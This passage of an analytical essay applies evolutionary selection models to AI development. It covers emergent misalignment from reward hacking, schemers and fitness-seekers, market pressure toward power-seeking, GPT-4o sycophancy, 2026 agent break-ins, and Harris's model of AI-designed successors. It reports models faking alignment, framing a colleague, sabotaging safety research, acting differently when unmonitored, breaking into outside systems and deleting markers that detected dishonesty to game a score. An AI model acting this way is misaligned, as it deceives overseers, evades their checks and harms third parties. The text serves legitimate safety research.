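A model can also inherit a rare behaviour that selection among answers then amplifies. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of cheating on reward tests, found that reinforcement learning can greatly increase cheating already latent in a model from earlier training, even if the model is otherwise weak. A developer who distils a new model from an old one could therefore pass on a flaw too rare to notice and find it common after the next round of training.

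Only developers could measure most of these inner terms. The calculation requires saved versions of the model from throughout its training, because comparing versions that are far apart works badly. When Soubki and colleagues compared versions only three updates apart at the start of training, a few answers had so much influence on the estimate that a sample of 512 gave only as much information as 6 to 12 equally weighted answers would. A model trained from scratch has no series of updates linking it to its predecessor, so comparing the two models' trait scores directly is more practical.

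### When models learn to cheat

Reward hacking means earning a reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A coding model might end its program before the tests run, so that the scoring software records no failures. This cheating earns the reward directly, so it is not a hitchhiker in the usual sense. The greater concern is that other bad behaviour will come with it.

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks that were open to reward hacking. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to cheat went on to fake agreement with their training, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Researchers call this kind of spread from narrow to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment.

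Attempts to reproduce the result with open models have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four models at AISI. When the instructions described the loopholes but asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most versions of the training. Misalignment beyond cheating appeared much less consistently. Even in the most misaligned of these runs, the average rate of misaligned behavior across all the tests was only 4 to 6 percent.

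One of those tests comes close to measuring power-seeking. The model works as a trading assistant and learns that its firm will expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. It can frame someone by fabricating a violation. In other runs, Golechha and colleagues taught the models about the loopholes through synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, instead of describing them in the instructions. One model then framed a colleague in 65 percent of trials, though its average across all tests was 12.8 percent. Its rise in overall misalignment was not clearly significant, because models also became slightly more misaligned in the same training with the loopholes closed. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, never learned to cheat from the documents alone. It did learn to cheat when given both documents and instructions, but its misalignment score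 fell.

Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which rewarded cheating. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so nearly every time, and their misalignment had risen along with their cheating. The researchers then repeated the training while telling the model that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. These models still cheated, but they scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts in their own models, so the method may not work in every case.

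Whether hitchhiking explains emergent misalignment depends on the definition of hitchhiking. Soubki and colleagues define a hitchhiker as a trait that the reward does not explicitly target and whose covariance with ω, averaged over training, is not zero. For a trait visible in the text, those covariances add up to the whole change in its level, so any untargeted trait of this kind that becomes more common is a hitchhiker, whatever the cause. This definition therefore includes emergent misalignment but does not explain why it occurs.

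The narrower claim that a trait spreads because it is more common in rewarded answers than in unrewarded ones would be an explanation. Coding exercises give a model no chance to frame a colleague, so reward would have to be correlated with something internal that framing and cheating share, such as a willingness to do what the developers would disapprove of. Inoculation prompting fits this account, because when the instructions allow cheating, rewarding it no longer favours disobedience, even though the rewarded code may be identical.

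Another of Jose and Stastny's experiments suggests that it would be hard to predict which traits will spread together. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models that had never seen the documents, so its stated view of cheating was a poor guide to what else the training would change.

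A direct test would track an internal feature linked to misaligned behaviour while a model learns to cheat, with and without inoculation prompting. If the narrower account is right, the feature should be more active in rewarded answers than in unrewarded ones during ordinary training, and this difference should be much smaller with the prompt. Soubki and colleagues' experiment does not settle this because they did not try to identify what their features represented.

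In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), reinforcement learning amplified a model's tendency to comply less when it believed nobody was monitoring it, although the reward did not favour scheming. This is some evidence that training can amplify an unrewarded trait that is closer to power-seeking than sycophancy is.

### The same behaviour from different motives

The behavioral selection model treats training as selecting cognitive patterns, its term for the motives behind an AI's answers. It is used to identify which patterns lead to actions in training that give those same patterns influence over the deployed AI. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes three main families of patterns that would do this as well as possible.

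Fitness-seekers aim for influence in deployment, or for something that leads to it, such as reward. Schemers want that influence as a means to some other goal. Kludges are bundles of narrower motives that together produce the behaviour training favours. A model that cheats on a coding test might belong to any of the three. It might want the reward, want to get through training unchanged to pursue its own goal later, or have acquired a habit of writing the expected answers into its code.

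*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* emphasises that all three could behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. In deployment, a schemer might disable oversight or influence the training of later models, while a kludge would be less likely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently. Power-seeking could therefore appear in deployment even if no training answer had shown it.

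In the Price equation, motives that produce exactly the same behaviour in training have the same fitness, so selection cannot change the balance between them. Their starting proportions and luck would decide which motive the finished model has. A trait score based only on training tasks would also be the same for all of them. To tell the motives apart, testers would have to put models in situations where the motives lead to different actions, preferably without the models recognising the test.

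The behavioral selection model leaves out processes that may matter more than selection. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says that reflection and deliberation might be the main cause of an AI system's motives. It also predicts that cultural processes will become important as AI systems gain better memory and communicate more effectively with one another. Motives could then change after training, during deployment.

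## Do models that seek power do better in the market?

Selection among lineages raises average power-seeking only if the covariance between growth and power-seeking is positive, regardless of how training changes individual models. Researchers disagree about the sign of this covariance. Hendrycks expects competition to favor models that gather resources and are hard to switch off. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that people choose AI systems much as breeders choose dogs, and that most breeders want obedience.

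### Why competition might reward power-seeking

Hendrycks suggests several ways power-seeking could help a model spread. An agent that gains resources or influence can do more of what its owner wants, so the owner keeps it and other firms adopt it. An agent can also last because removing it is inconvenient. He expects a company to deactivate a system that is easy to deactivate far more often than one its daily operations depend on. Deception could also help, because users who know less than an AI system may reward it for confirming what they already believe.

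Loose rules could also be an advantage. Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law, so it can do better by occasionally doing so. But this works only if the agent judges the risks well, because one large fine or lost contract could cancel many small gains.

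Hendrycks expects human oversight to weaken gradually. People will check an agent's work carefully at first, then stop after months without a correction to save time. They will then give the agent broader goals, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. Firms that refuse will lose to firms that accept this. As a precedent, he cites Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 using rules that people could inspect. Deep learning displaced such programs because it performed better on more tasks, although its decisions are much harder to understand. Developers gave up transparency for performance in that case, but this does not show that they will accept power-seeking.

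He also rejects the idea that humans can solve the problem by choosing which traits to keep, because competition limits developers' choices. If one company removes a selfish trait that helps its product, another can keep the trait and take the customers. By the time the harm becomes obvious, people may depend too heavily on the system to withdraw it.

Hendrycks's main conclusion is weaker than it sounds because he defines selfishness broadly, as spreading at others' expense. This covers software that takes over a task and leaves a worker unemployed, so a popular and perfectly obedient assistant could qualify. He accepts that selfishness and power-seeking don't always go together, since an agent that hoards power may do worse than one that shares it with its offspring. Selection could therefore favour AI that is selfish in his sense while average power-seeking fell.

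### AI development as domestication

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks argues that selection acts on AI by defining natural selection broadly enough to include deliberate breeding, but then draws his conclusions from blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces. Blind selection tends to produce selfish animals because those that protect themselves and gather resources usually leave more offspring. Breeding instead produces the traits the breeder wants. For example, people often kill dogs that attack humans, or stop them from breeding, so aggression lowers a dog's fitness.

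In their account, a population is domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Developers decide which models to train, release and retire, so current AI systems are domesticated. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous. Breeders selected some fighting dogs for viciousness, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. Such a system would not be power-seeking in the sense used here as long as it stayed within its orders.

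Boudry and Friederich argue that fierce competition can make products safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures that contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite early predictions that competition would erode standards. They attribute such improvements to customers' preferences, regulation, liability law and better engineering.

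They acknowledge that AI differs from aircraft and reactors. Reactors fail in a few well-understood ways, whereas a general-purpose AI system could cause harm in many ways, and its developers understand little of how it works inside. They answer that breeders managed without knowing any genetics. But they also mention that breeders sometimes reactivated a dormant gene and got poisonous potatoes. Belyaev's foxes, which acquired floppy ears when he selected them for tameness, are a milder example. People who select for one trait can unknowingly select for another that comes with it. AI developers who choose the most capable model could be selecting for power-seeking in this way.

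An AI system could also hide its selfishness from the people choosing it. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would have to be selfish already, so the argument assumes what it is meant to explain. They add that in a truly Darwinian version of the argument, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without provoking an effective response. The first reply is weaker than the second, because training can amplify behaviour that nobody rewarded, so the initial selfishness does not have to come from the market.

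Boudry and Friederich do accept that selfish traits would probably emerge under some conditions. AI systems might begin to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money, which they compare to domestic animals going feral. This could happen through human error, or someone could deliberately set up a contest like the "Robotic Park" imagined by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, where robots fight for control of the factory that builds their successors.

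### What each side needs to be true

Calling the selection natural or artificial doesn't change the covariance, which means much of the dispute over terms doesn't affect the forecast. Hendrycks's argument holds only if power-seeking brings a growth advantage large enough to outweigh lost customers, legal penalties and developers' corrections. Boudry and Friederich's argument holds only if the people who choose AI systems notice power-seeking, dislike it enough to give up some performance to avoid it, and can still switch systems.

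Their aviation example is favourable in one respect, because passengers suffer if the plane crashes. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers may harm someone who never bought it, and its owner may even benefit. Customers' self-interest then offers little protection. Nuclear power is closer to this case, since an accident threatens people who did not choose the reactor. Boudry (2025), in an essay also called *The Selfish Machine*, credits much of that industry's safety to the public's fear of radiation, which led to strict regulation. Boudry also notes that customers complain when chatbots are so cautious that they are boring, so buyers do not always want the tamest model.

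### Direct and indirect selection

A positive covariance could arise just because customers prefer capable models and capable models seek power more often. Biologists face the same problem because animals' traits tend to vary together. Lande and Arnold (1983) addressed it with a regression that estimates each trait's effect on fitness while holding the other measured traits constant.

CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits* illustrates the method with finches on a Galápagos island. During a drought in 1977 most of the birds died, and the survivors were larger in every trait researchers measured. The regression showed that selection mainly favoured heavier birds with deeper beaks. It showed no evidence of selection on beak length, which may have increased only because longer beaks tend to be deeper and belong to heavier birds.

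The two kinds of effect can also have opposite signs. Suppose four lineages, D, E, F and G, each hold a quarter of all computing power. Capability, x, is the fraction of customers' tasks a model can complete.

| Lineage | Capability, x | Power-seeking score, z | Fitness, w |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| E | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| F | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| G | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

Mean fitness is 1.2 and the average power-seeking score is 0.3. The covariance between fitness and power-seeking is +0.01, so the selection term is 0.01/1.2, or 0.0083, and the average score rises to about 0.308. Regressing fitness on power-seeking alone gives a slope of +0.5.

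But customers in this example dislike power-seeking. D and E are equally capable, and E, which seeks more power, grows more slowly. The same is true of F and G. To separate the effects, one fits

w = a + bz + dx + e

where a is a constant, b is the direct effect of power-seeking, d is the direct effect of capability, and e is whatever the two traits leave unexplained. The variance of power-seeking is 0.02, the variance of capability is 0.04, and the covariance between the two traits is 0.02. Capability has a covariance of 0.03 with fitness. The fitted values must therefore satisfy

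0.01 = 0.02b + 0.02d

0.03 = 0.02b + 0.04d

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives d = 1, and so b = −0.5. The selection term splits in the same way:

Cov(w, z)/w̄ = b × Var(z)/w̄ + d × Cov(x, z)/w̄

The direct part is −0.0083 and the indirect part is +0.0167. Power-seeking spreads even though customers punish it, because it is correlated with capability, which they reward twice as strongly. If power-seeking and capability were unrelated, only the direct part would remain, and the average would fall to about 0.292. If customers could not detect power-seeking, b would be zero and the average would rise to about 0.317.

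Such reversals need not be rare. *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023) describes one of Lande and Arnold's own examples, which compared bugs that survived a storm on Lake Michigan with bugs that died. Selection favoured a larger thorax but shorter wings, although both traits are related to body size.

The regression can separate the effects of only the traits that researchers measure, as Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) point out. If power-seeking models also tended to be cheaper, and the analysis left out price, the effect of low prices would appear as an effect of power-seeking. Controlling for capability can instead hide a real effect of power-seeking. Hendrycks argues partly that extra resources help an agent finish its work. If x counts tasks that a model completed by taking access it should not have had, holding x constant removes that advantage. Testers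 should therefore measure capability on tasks that offer no extra access to take.

It is also unclear whether more capable models seek more power. In SysAdmin, the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller model in its family suggests that they do. But in AISI's data, newer models, which are usually more capable, scored lower on average than their predecessors.

### Users liked a flattering model

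Sycophancy is the best-documented case of a trait that users favoured and a developer did not want. In April 2025, OpenAI tested several versions of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on small groups of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) cites four employees who said that users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had said that it felt off and was too eager to flatter.

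OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional reward. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. None of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy specifically. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April, after users complained.

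The quick withdrawal fits the domestication account, since the breeder saw an unwanted trait and removed it, but later events fit it less well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. In August OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which flattered users less and challenged delusional thinking, and some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

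Short tests may exaggerate how much users value flattery. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). A user who enjoys compliments for a week might tire of them after a month. The test groups also liked HH, while the most vocal users hated it after the release, but these may have been different people.

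The case is only indirect evidence about power-seeking. Users see flattery in every answer and may enjoy it, but they get no enjoyment from an agent keeping a password it doesn't need, and they may never find out. The case does show that a developer under competitive pressure can trust usage figures over its own testers' doubts. A developer could do the same with an agent that finishes more tasks by exceeding its permissions, if customers see the finished work but not how it was done.

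Customer preferences can also affect both terms of the Price equation. If people move to ChatGPT because it flatters them, its lineage gains computing power, and that gain counts in the selection term. If OpenAI picks HH over other candidates because test users like it, the preference changes the next model in the lineage, and that change counts in the transmission term. A study of market shares alone would miss the second effect.

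### Autonomous agents and the incidents of 2026

McKinsey reported in August 2026 that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. This supports Hendrycks's forecast that competition would lead people to delegate more, but an agent can have autonomy without seeking power. If customers widen an agent's permissions, an action that once counted as power-seeking may no longer count. The average trait score could then fall while AI systems gained control of more money and computers. Tracking the risk therefore requires a separate measure of how much access people give AI systems.

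Events in the summer of 2026 might have tested whether customers leave developers whose models exceed their permissions. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation, according to METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI. The same month, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models. There is little sign that customers left OpenAI afterwards. The Business Times reported in August that the company's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, and Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put its recurring revenue near $70 billion at the end of September. The figures may not be comparable, and revenue might have grown faster without the incident.

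The summer was a poor test of customers' preferences. The agents harmed outside organisations, not the companies paying for them. The two leading developers both disclosed incidents within a few weeks, so a customer who left one could not easily find a leading rival with a clean record. Many contracts had probably not come up for renewal yet, either. Lande and Arnold suggested that natural selection may be concentrated in short periods of high mortality. Similarly, customers might ignore misconduct for years until one serious loss makes many of them leave at once.

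Comparing only two companies can't establish whether the covariance between power-seeking and revenue growth is positive or negative either. Anthropic's revenue grew faster than OpenAI's, but its Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower power-seeking rate in SysAdmin than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so the covariance is negative. It becomes positive if refusing an order to stop counts as power-seeking.

The clearest recent example of a developer selecting against such behaviour is OpenAI's decision to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October 2026. Reuters reported the decision in September, citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Exceeding that scope is close to power-seeking as defined here, although an agent can do so without gaining resources or access.

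OpenAI overruled its testers on GPT-4o and reversed the decision after release, but it acted on GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use the model, which is how domestication should work. However, OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, so its decision does not show what a developer would do under ordinary scrutiny, or what a less prominent one would do now.

Shelving the model also lowers the transmission term of the Price equation, because it keeps a possibly high-scoring successor out of the population. But if OpenAI loses customers to less careful rivals while it waits, the selection term rises. Hendrycks's argument depends on that rise being large, and nobody has yet measured it.

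On this evidence, the direct effect of power-seeking on a model's market success is probably negative where customers can see it and are harmed by it, and close to zero where they cannot see it. Those who benefit from it may even reward it. The sign of the total covariance depends on whether the most capable models also seek more power, and the available tests give conflicting results on this.

### How to measure the effect

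None of the behavioural studies described earlier relates its scores to usage, and researchers do not seem to have published a regression of usage on power-seeking. They could run one using Lande and Arnold's method without first solving the problem of heritability. As Svensson emphasises, selection acts on traits whether or not offspring inherit them, so biologists can study selection and inheritance separately.

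The observational version would follow as many models as possible over several three-month cycles. At the start of each cycle, testers would measure every model's power-seeking and capability. Developers or cloud companies would report, in confidence, how much computing power each model used at the start and end of the cycle. The regression would relate growth in computing power used to power-seeking, holding capability, price, speed and time since release constant. Squared terms, which Lande and Arnold also included, would show whether customers tolerate a little overreach but abandon a model that oversteps often.

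Such a study would need far more data than the 23 models in AISI's comparison. Suppose that increasing power-seeking by one standard deviation changes growth by a tenth of a standard deviation, and that the measured traits explain little of the variation in growth. Getting an estimate two standard errors from zero would take about 400 independent observations if power-seeking and capability were uncorrelated, and about 625 if their correlation were 0.6, because fewer models would differ in one trait without differing in the other. Repeated measurements of the same model, or measurements of several models from one developer, are not independent, so each would add less information.

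A randomised experiment could measure the direct effect with fewer assumptions. A developer could train a second version of an existing agent to stay more strictly within its permissions, check that the two versions are otherwise equally capable, and randomly assign consenting business customers to one or the other. With about 6,000 customers in each group, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between renewal rates of 80 and 82 percent. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so the largest developers could probably recruit enough businesses. The experiment should last until contracts come up for renewal, because a test of a few days could repeat the mistake OpenAI made with GPT-4o.

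Half the customers in each group should also receive a plain record of every action that exceeded the agent's permissions. If customers leave the less restrained version only when they receive the record, they dislike power-seeking but cannot normally see it. If they stay even with the record, Boudry and Friederich cannot count on customers to act as breeders, and developers, courts or regulators would have to select against power-seeking instead.

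## What changes when AI models design their successors?

So far, people have decided both which models spread and what their successors look like. AI models that design their successors would make the second decision themselves. Fisher's theorem is a poor guide to such a population because it predicts average fitness only if successors are as fit as the models they replace.

Harris shows that the forecast can fail badly, using the example of a single line of programs in which each program designs exactly one successor. Suppose the first has a fitness of 1.2, the second 1.1, the third 1.0, and so on. Only one program exists at a time, so the variance in fitness is always zero and Fisher's theorem predicts no change, but fitness falls by 0.1 in every cycle. In the Price equation, the selection term is 0 and the transmission term is −0.1. Selection cannot stop the decline because there is never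 a better program to select. Power-seeking could rise in the same way, without any competition between programs.

A capable system might design a less fit successor by mistake or, as Harris suggests, because that design could be a necessary step towards a much better one.

Biologists know a milder form of the problem. Most mutations that affect fitness reduce it, so a very well-adapted organism tends to have slightly less fit offspring. On a fitness landscape, a narrow peak represents organisms that any small change would ruin. A population on a lower but broader peak can outgrow one on a narrow peak, which biologists call survival of the flattest. With two traits, Harris's formula gives long-run growth of only 0.34 per generation for a peak of height 2 if a typical mutation is twice the peak's width, but 1.23 for a peak of height 1.5 if a typical mutation is a fifth of the peak's width.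 Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect. Because mutations are random and roughly reversible, a biological population can settle into a balance between mutation and selection. But a redesigned program may have almost nothing in common with its predecessor, and nothing ensures that a population of such programs will settle.

### A tree of possible programs

Harris therefore replaces mutation with a one-way path through a tree. The first program is at the root, and branches lead from each program to the successors it might design. The tree is infinite because the number of possible programs is practically unlimited. Even the number of programs that would fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits, although nearly all of those programs would crash or do nothing useful.

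Two quantities determine how the population moves through the tree. The design kernel, Q, gives the probability that a program proposes each possible successor, provided it proposes one at all. These probabilities follow from the program's code and the computer it runs on, so people control only the fitness, f. The computing power y of program n in the next cycle is then

yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

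where the sum runs over all possible parents m. For example, suppose a program runs on 100 chips, has a fitness of 1.5, and proposes one design 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent of the time. The first design receives 120 chips and the second 30.

### Lineage exponents

A program's fitness can be a poor predictor of how well its descendants will do. Suppose programs H and J start with equal computing power. H has a fitness of 1.5, but all its descendants have a fitness of 0.8. J has a fitness of 1.0, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.4. After one cycle, H's descendants hold 60 percent of computing power. After two cycles, J's descendants hold 54 percent, and in the long run their share approaches 100 percent.

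In the first cycle, average fitness falls from 1.25 to 1.04. The variance in fitness is 0.0625, so selection alone would have raised the average by 0.05. But the transmission term is −0.26, because H's line, which received more of the computing power, got much worse.

To describe long-run success, Harris defines a lineage exponent. If one unit of computing power at program n grows to Zₙ(s) units among its descendants after s cycles, the exponent is

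gₙ = the limit of Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s grows

This is the geometric mean of the lineage's growth factors per cycle, used because growth compounds. H's exponent is 0.8 and J's is 1.4. A lineage with a higher exponent than all the others combined takes over the population.

A program's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the program's descendants are also the ancestor's. Each new design can therefore preserve the lineage's long-run potential or lose some of it.

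Harris illustrates this with a tree in which every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter than its parent and the other less fit by the same amount. The root has a fitness of 1, and the change in fitness halves each round, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125. Each digit in the names below is a step from the root, with 1 for the fitter successor and 0 for the less fit one.

| Program | Round | Fitness | Share of computing power in that round | Lineage exponent |
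|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 11 | 2 | 1.75 | 37.5% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.25 | 37.5% | 1.5 |
| 01 | 2 | 0.75 | 12.5% | 1.0 |
| 00 | 2 | 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.5 |

In this tree, a program's exponent equals the highest fitness that its descendants can approach. Program 10 is fitter than the root, but its descendants cannot exceed 1.5, so their share eventually shrinks toward zero. Only the line that takes the better branch every time keeps an exponent of 2, although no program ever reaches a fitness of 2. By the third round, descendants of program 1 already hold 90 percent of computing power.

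Fisher's theorem happens to work here. Average fitness is 1 in the first two rounds, then 1.25 and 1.45, as the theorem predicts from the variance in fitness. Successors differ a great deal from their designers, but the differences average to zero, so the Price equation's transmission term is zero. The prediction fails when successors are better or worse on average than their designers.

Nobody could measure the lineage exponent of a new AI model, since it depends on every successor the model will ever have. Some lineages don't have an exponent. For example, if fitness alternates between 1 and 2 over rapidly lengthening periods, the long-run average never converges.

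### When fitness has to rise

Harris proves that average fitness approaches its maximum if programs reliably leave copies of themselves. His locking condition requires every program to have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy, which is a successor that has the same fitness and only ever produces more copies of itself.

Locking reverses the decline in the single line of programs whose fitness fell by 0.1 per cycle. Without locking, fitness drops from 1.2 to 0.2 in ten cycles. If a tenth of each program's successors are locked copies, average fitness still falls at first, to 0.90 after five cycles, because most computing power goes to worse and worse designs. But locked copies of the first program keep growing by a factor of 1.2 each cycle while everything else grows more slowly, so average fitness recovers to 1.12 after ten cycles and 1.18 after twenty.

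The general theorem also requires a limit on how high fitness can go. Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and η is 10 percent. The locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 then multiply by more than 1.9 per cycle, and their successors always stay in that group.

The rest of the population grows more slowly than the locked group. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less grow by a factor of at most 1.9. Unlocked programs with a higher fitness pass at least a tenth of their computing power to locked copies, so the part that stays outside the group grows by a factor of at most 0.9 × 2, or 1.8. The locked group therefore takes over, and average fitness ends up at 1.9 or more. The same argument works for any number below 2, so average fitness converges to 2.

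Locking gives a small part of the population the faithful inheritance that Fisher's theorem needs, and selection then spreads that part. A weaker condition, without locking, is that every program has at least a 10 percent chance of producing a successor as fit as itself. Harris can then guarantee only that long-run growth is at least a tenth of the maximum fitness. If the maximum is 2, the population could shrink by 80 percent per cycle.

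AI companies can approximate locking by storing old weights and running them again. But in Harris's model a program's fitness never changes, whereas a real model loses customers when better rivals appear. A perfect copy of a leading model from 2023 would attract little computing power today. The theorem also gives no estimate of how many cycles convergence takes.

If fitness has no upper limit, locking does not prevent large numbers of failures. A new program can be so fit that its successors vastly outnumber all earlier programs, including the locked copies. If most of those successors are useless, the fraction of the population with zero fitness can then be nearly 1 − η, even though average fitness is enormous.

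A program with high fitness also isn't necessarily useful to people. Harris shows that if a program's expected usefulness depends smoothly on its fitness, and the possible harm is limited, average usefulness converges to that of the fittest programs, which could be good or bad. If a single faulty program could cause unlimited harm, even a shrinking share of low-fitness programs could make the expected outcome catastrophic.

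### Selection for deception

What happens if people sometimes reward a program for fooling them? Harris divides fitness into two parts,

f = f_C + f_D

where f_C comes from real capability and f_D from deceiving the people who evaluate the program. He assumes that the two evolve independently, so a deceptive program is neither more nor less likely than an honest one to design a capable successor. With locking and a limit on fitness, both parts then converge to their highest reachable values.

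If capability can add at most 1.5 to a program's fitness and deception at most 0.4, the maximum fitness is 1.9. The most capable completely honest programs reach only 1.5, so slightly deceptive programs with the same capability outgrow them. Average fitness can approach 1.9 only if both capability and deception approach their maximums. Increasing the fitness contribution of capability does not remove the advantage of deception, which can still add up to 0.4.

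The proof applies to deception and to any other behaviour that brings a program more computing power and evolves independently of capability. Power-seeking would qualify if it helps models grow, which existing evidence cannot establish.

The assumption of independence may not hold. If deceiving evaluators takes effort away from real work, a gain of 0.4 from deception might come with a loss of 0.5 in capability, and the fittest programs would be honest. Evaluators might also catch deception and punish it. Then f_D would be negative for the deceptive programs, and by the same theorem they would die out. But the population converges on the fittest strategy, so it would still become deceptive if the programs could reach even one kind of deception that reliably fools the evaluators.

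Small rewards for deception could also take a long time to matter. If deception raises fitness from 1.90 to 1.92, deceptive programs need about 440 cycles to grow from 1 percent of the population to half.

### Would objective tests help?

Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of human judgment. Persuasion does not affect software that checks whether a calculation is correct, so deceiving people would no longer increase f_D. He concedes that programs could still score well through reward hacking.

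That concession is serious because his own theorem applies to gaming the test as well as to deception. If f_D is the number of points a program gains by gaming the test, selection drives gaming to its maximum.

Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system whose agents modify their own code and keep the versions that score well. Evaluators had added markers to the agents' logs to detect when an agent only pretended to have used a tool. One descendant removed the markers, which disabled this check on its honesty, and achieved a perfect automated score without persuading any human evaluator.

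Gaming tests and deceiving people may also evolve together, as they did in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiments, although attempts to reproduce those experiments had mixed results. If the two are even modestly correlated, automated tests could indirectly select for the deception they were supposed to avoid.

Many important behaviours are also hard to score without human judgment, as the AI judge's false alarms in SysAdmin showed. Some numbers that look objective, such as the usage figures that favoured the flattering version of GPT-4o, still depend on pleasing people.

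Objective tests are most convincing for tasks such as mathematical proofs, where software can check the whole answer. They are less suited to judging whether an agent took more access than it needed. Harris calls his conclusion provisional and claims only that automated assessment may reduce selection for deceiving human evaluators.

### What the model leaves out

In Harris's model, programs do not communicate, form coalitions or compete strategically. They cannot change how they design successors after seeing what other programs do or what people reward. People do not respond to the programs' behaviour either, so nobody tightens a test after finding that programs game it. The tree also rules out merging two programs or reusing parts of an older one, both of which developers already do.

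The model also leaves out chance. It treats computing power as infinitely divisible, so a locked copy that makes up a billionth of the population keeps growing steadily. In reality, its developer might delete it or never run it.

For power-seeking, the most important assumption is that people control all the computing power. A program that acquired its own servers would determine part of its own fitness, and people could no longer reduce that part by changing their tests.

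### Selection, learning and search

Harris proves where a population ends up under certain conditions, but not how fast it gets there. Lo and Zhao compare speeds in their November 2026 companion paper, using a much simpler population.

Each individual chooses one of two actions. In every generation, one action succeeds for everyone who chose it, and those who chose the other leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds 60 percent of the time, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 60 percent of its members choose it. A lineage whose members all made the same choice would eventually choose wrong and die out.

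At the start, the first action's chance of success rises permanently from 40 to 60 percent. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already chooses this action 60 percent of the time, while the others still choose it 40 percent. Lo and Zhao then count how many generations the population takes to eliminate most of the loss of growth caused by its outdated behaviour.

The comparison covers three mechanisms. In Darwinian evolution, lineages never change their behaviour, and the better one gradually takes over. In Lamarckian evolution, the outdated lineage also learns, closing 10 percent of its remaining gap in each generation and passing the improvement on. In agent-directed evolution, the outdated lineage first creates one or more variants of itself, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as in the Lamarckian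 case.

| Mechanism | Generations to cut lost growth by 90% | By 99% | By 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| Selection and learning | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Selection, learning and search with 1 variant | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Selection, learning and search with 10 variants | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

If a generation lasted three months, cutting the lost growth by 99 percent would take about 36 years with selection alone, five and a half years with learning, and a year and a half with learning and one variant.

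Selection is slow here because the better lineage starts out extremely rare. Learning shrinks the outdated lineage's gap from 20 percentage points to 18 after one generation, 16.2 after two and about 2 after 22, whether or not a better lineage exists. Lost growth is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so closing nine-tenths of the gap recovers about 99 percent of the lost growth. In the Price equation, learning acts through the transmission term, so it doesn't require variation between lineages.

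Learning beats selection in the long run only if it is fast enough. The condition is

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

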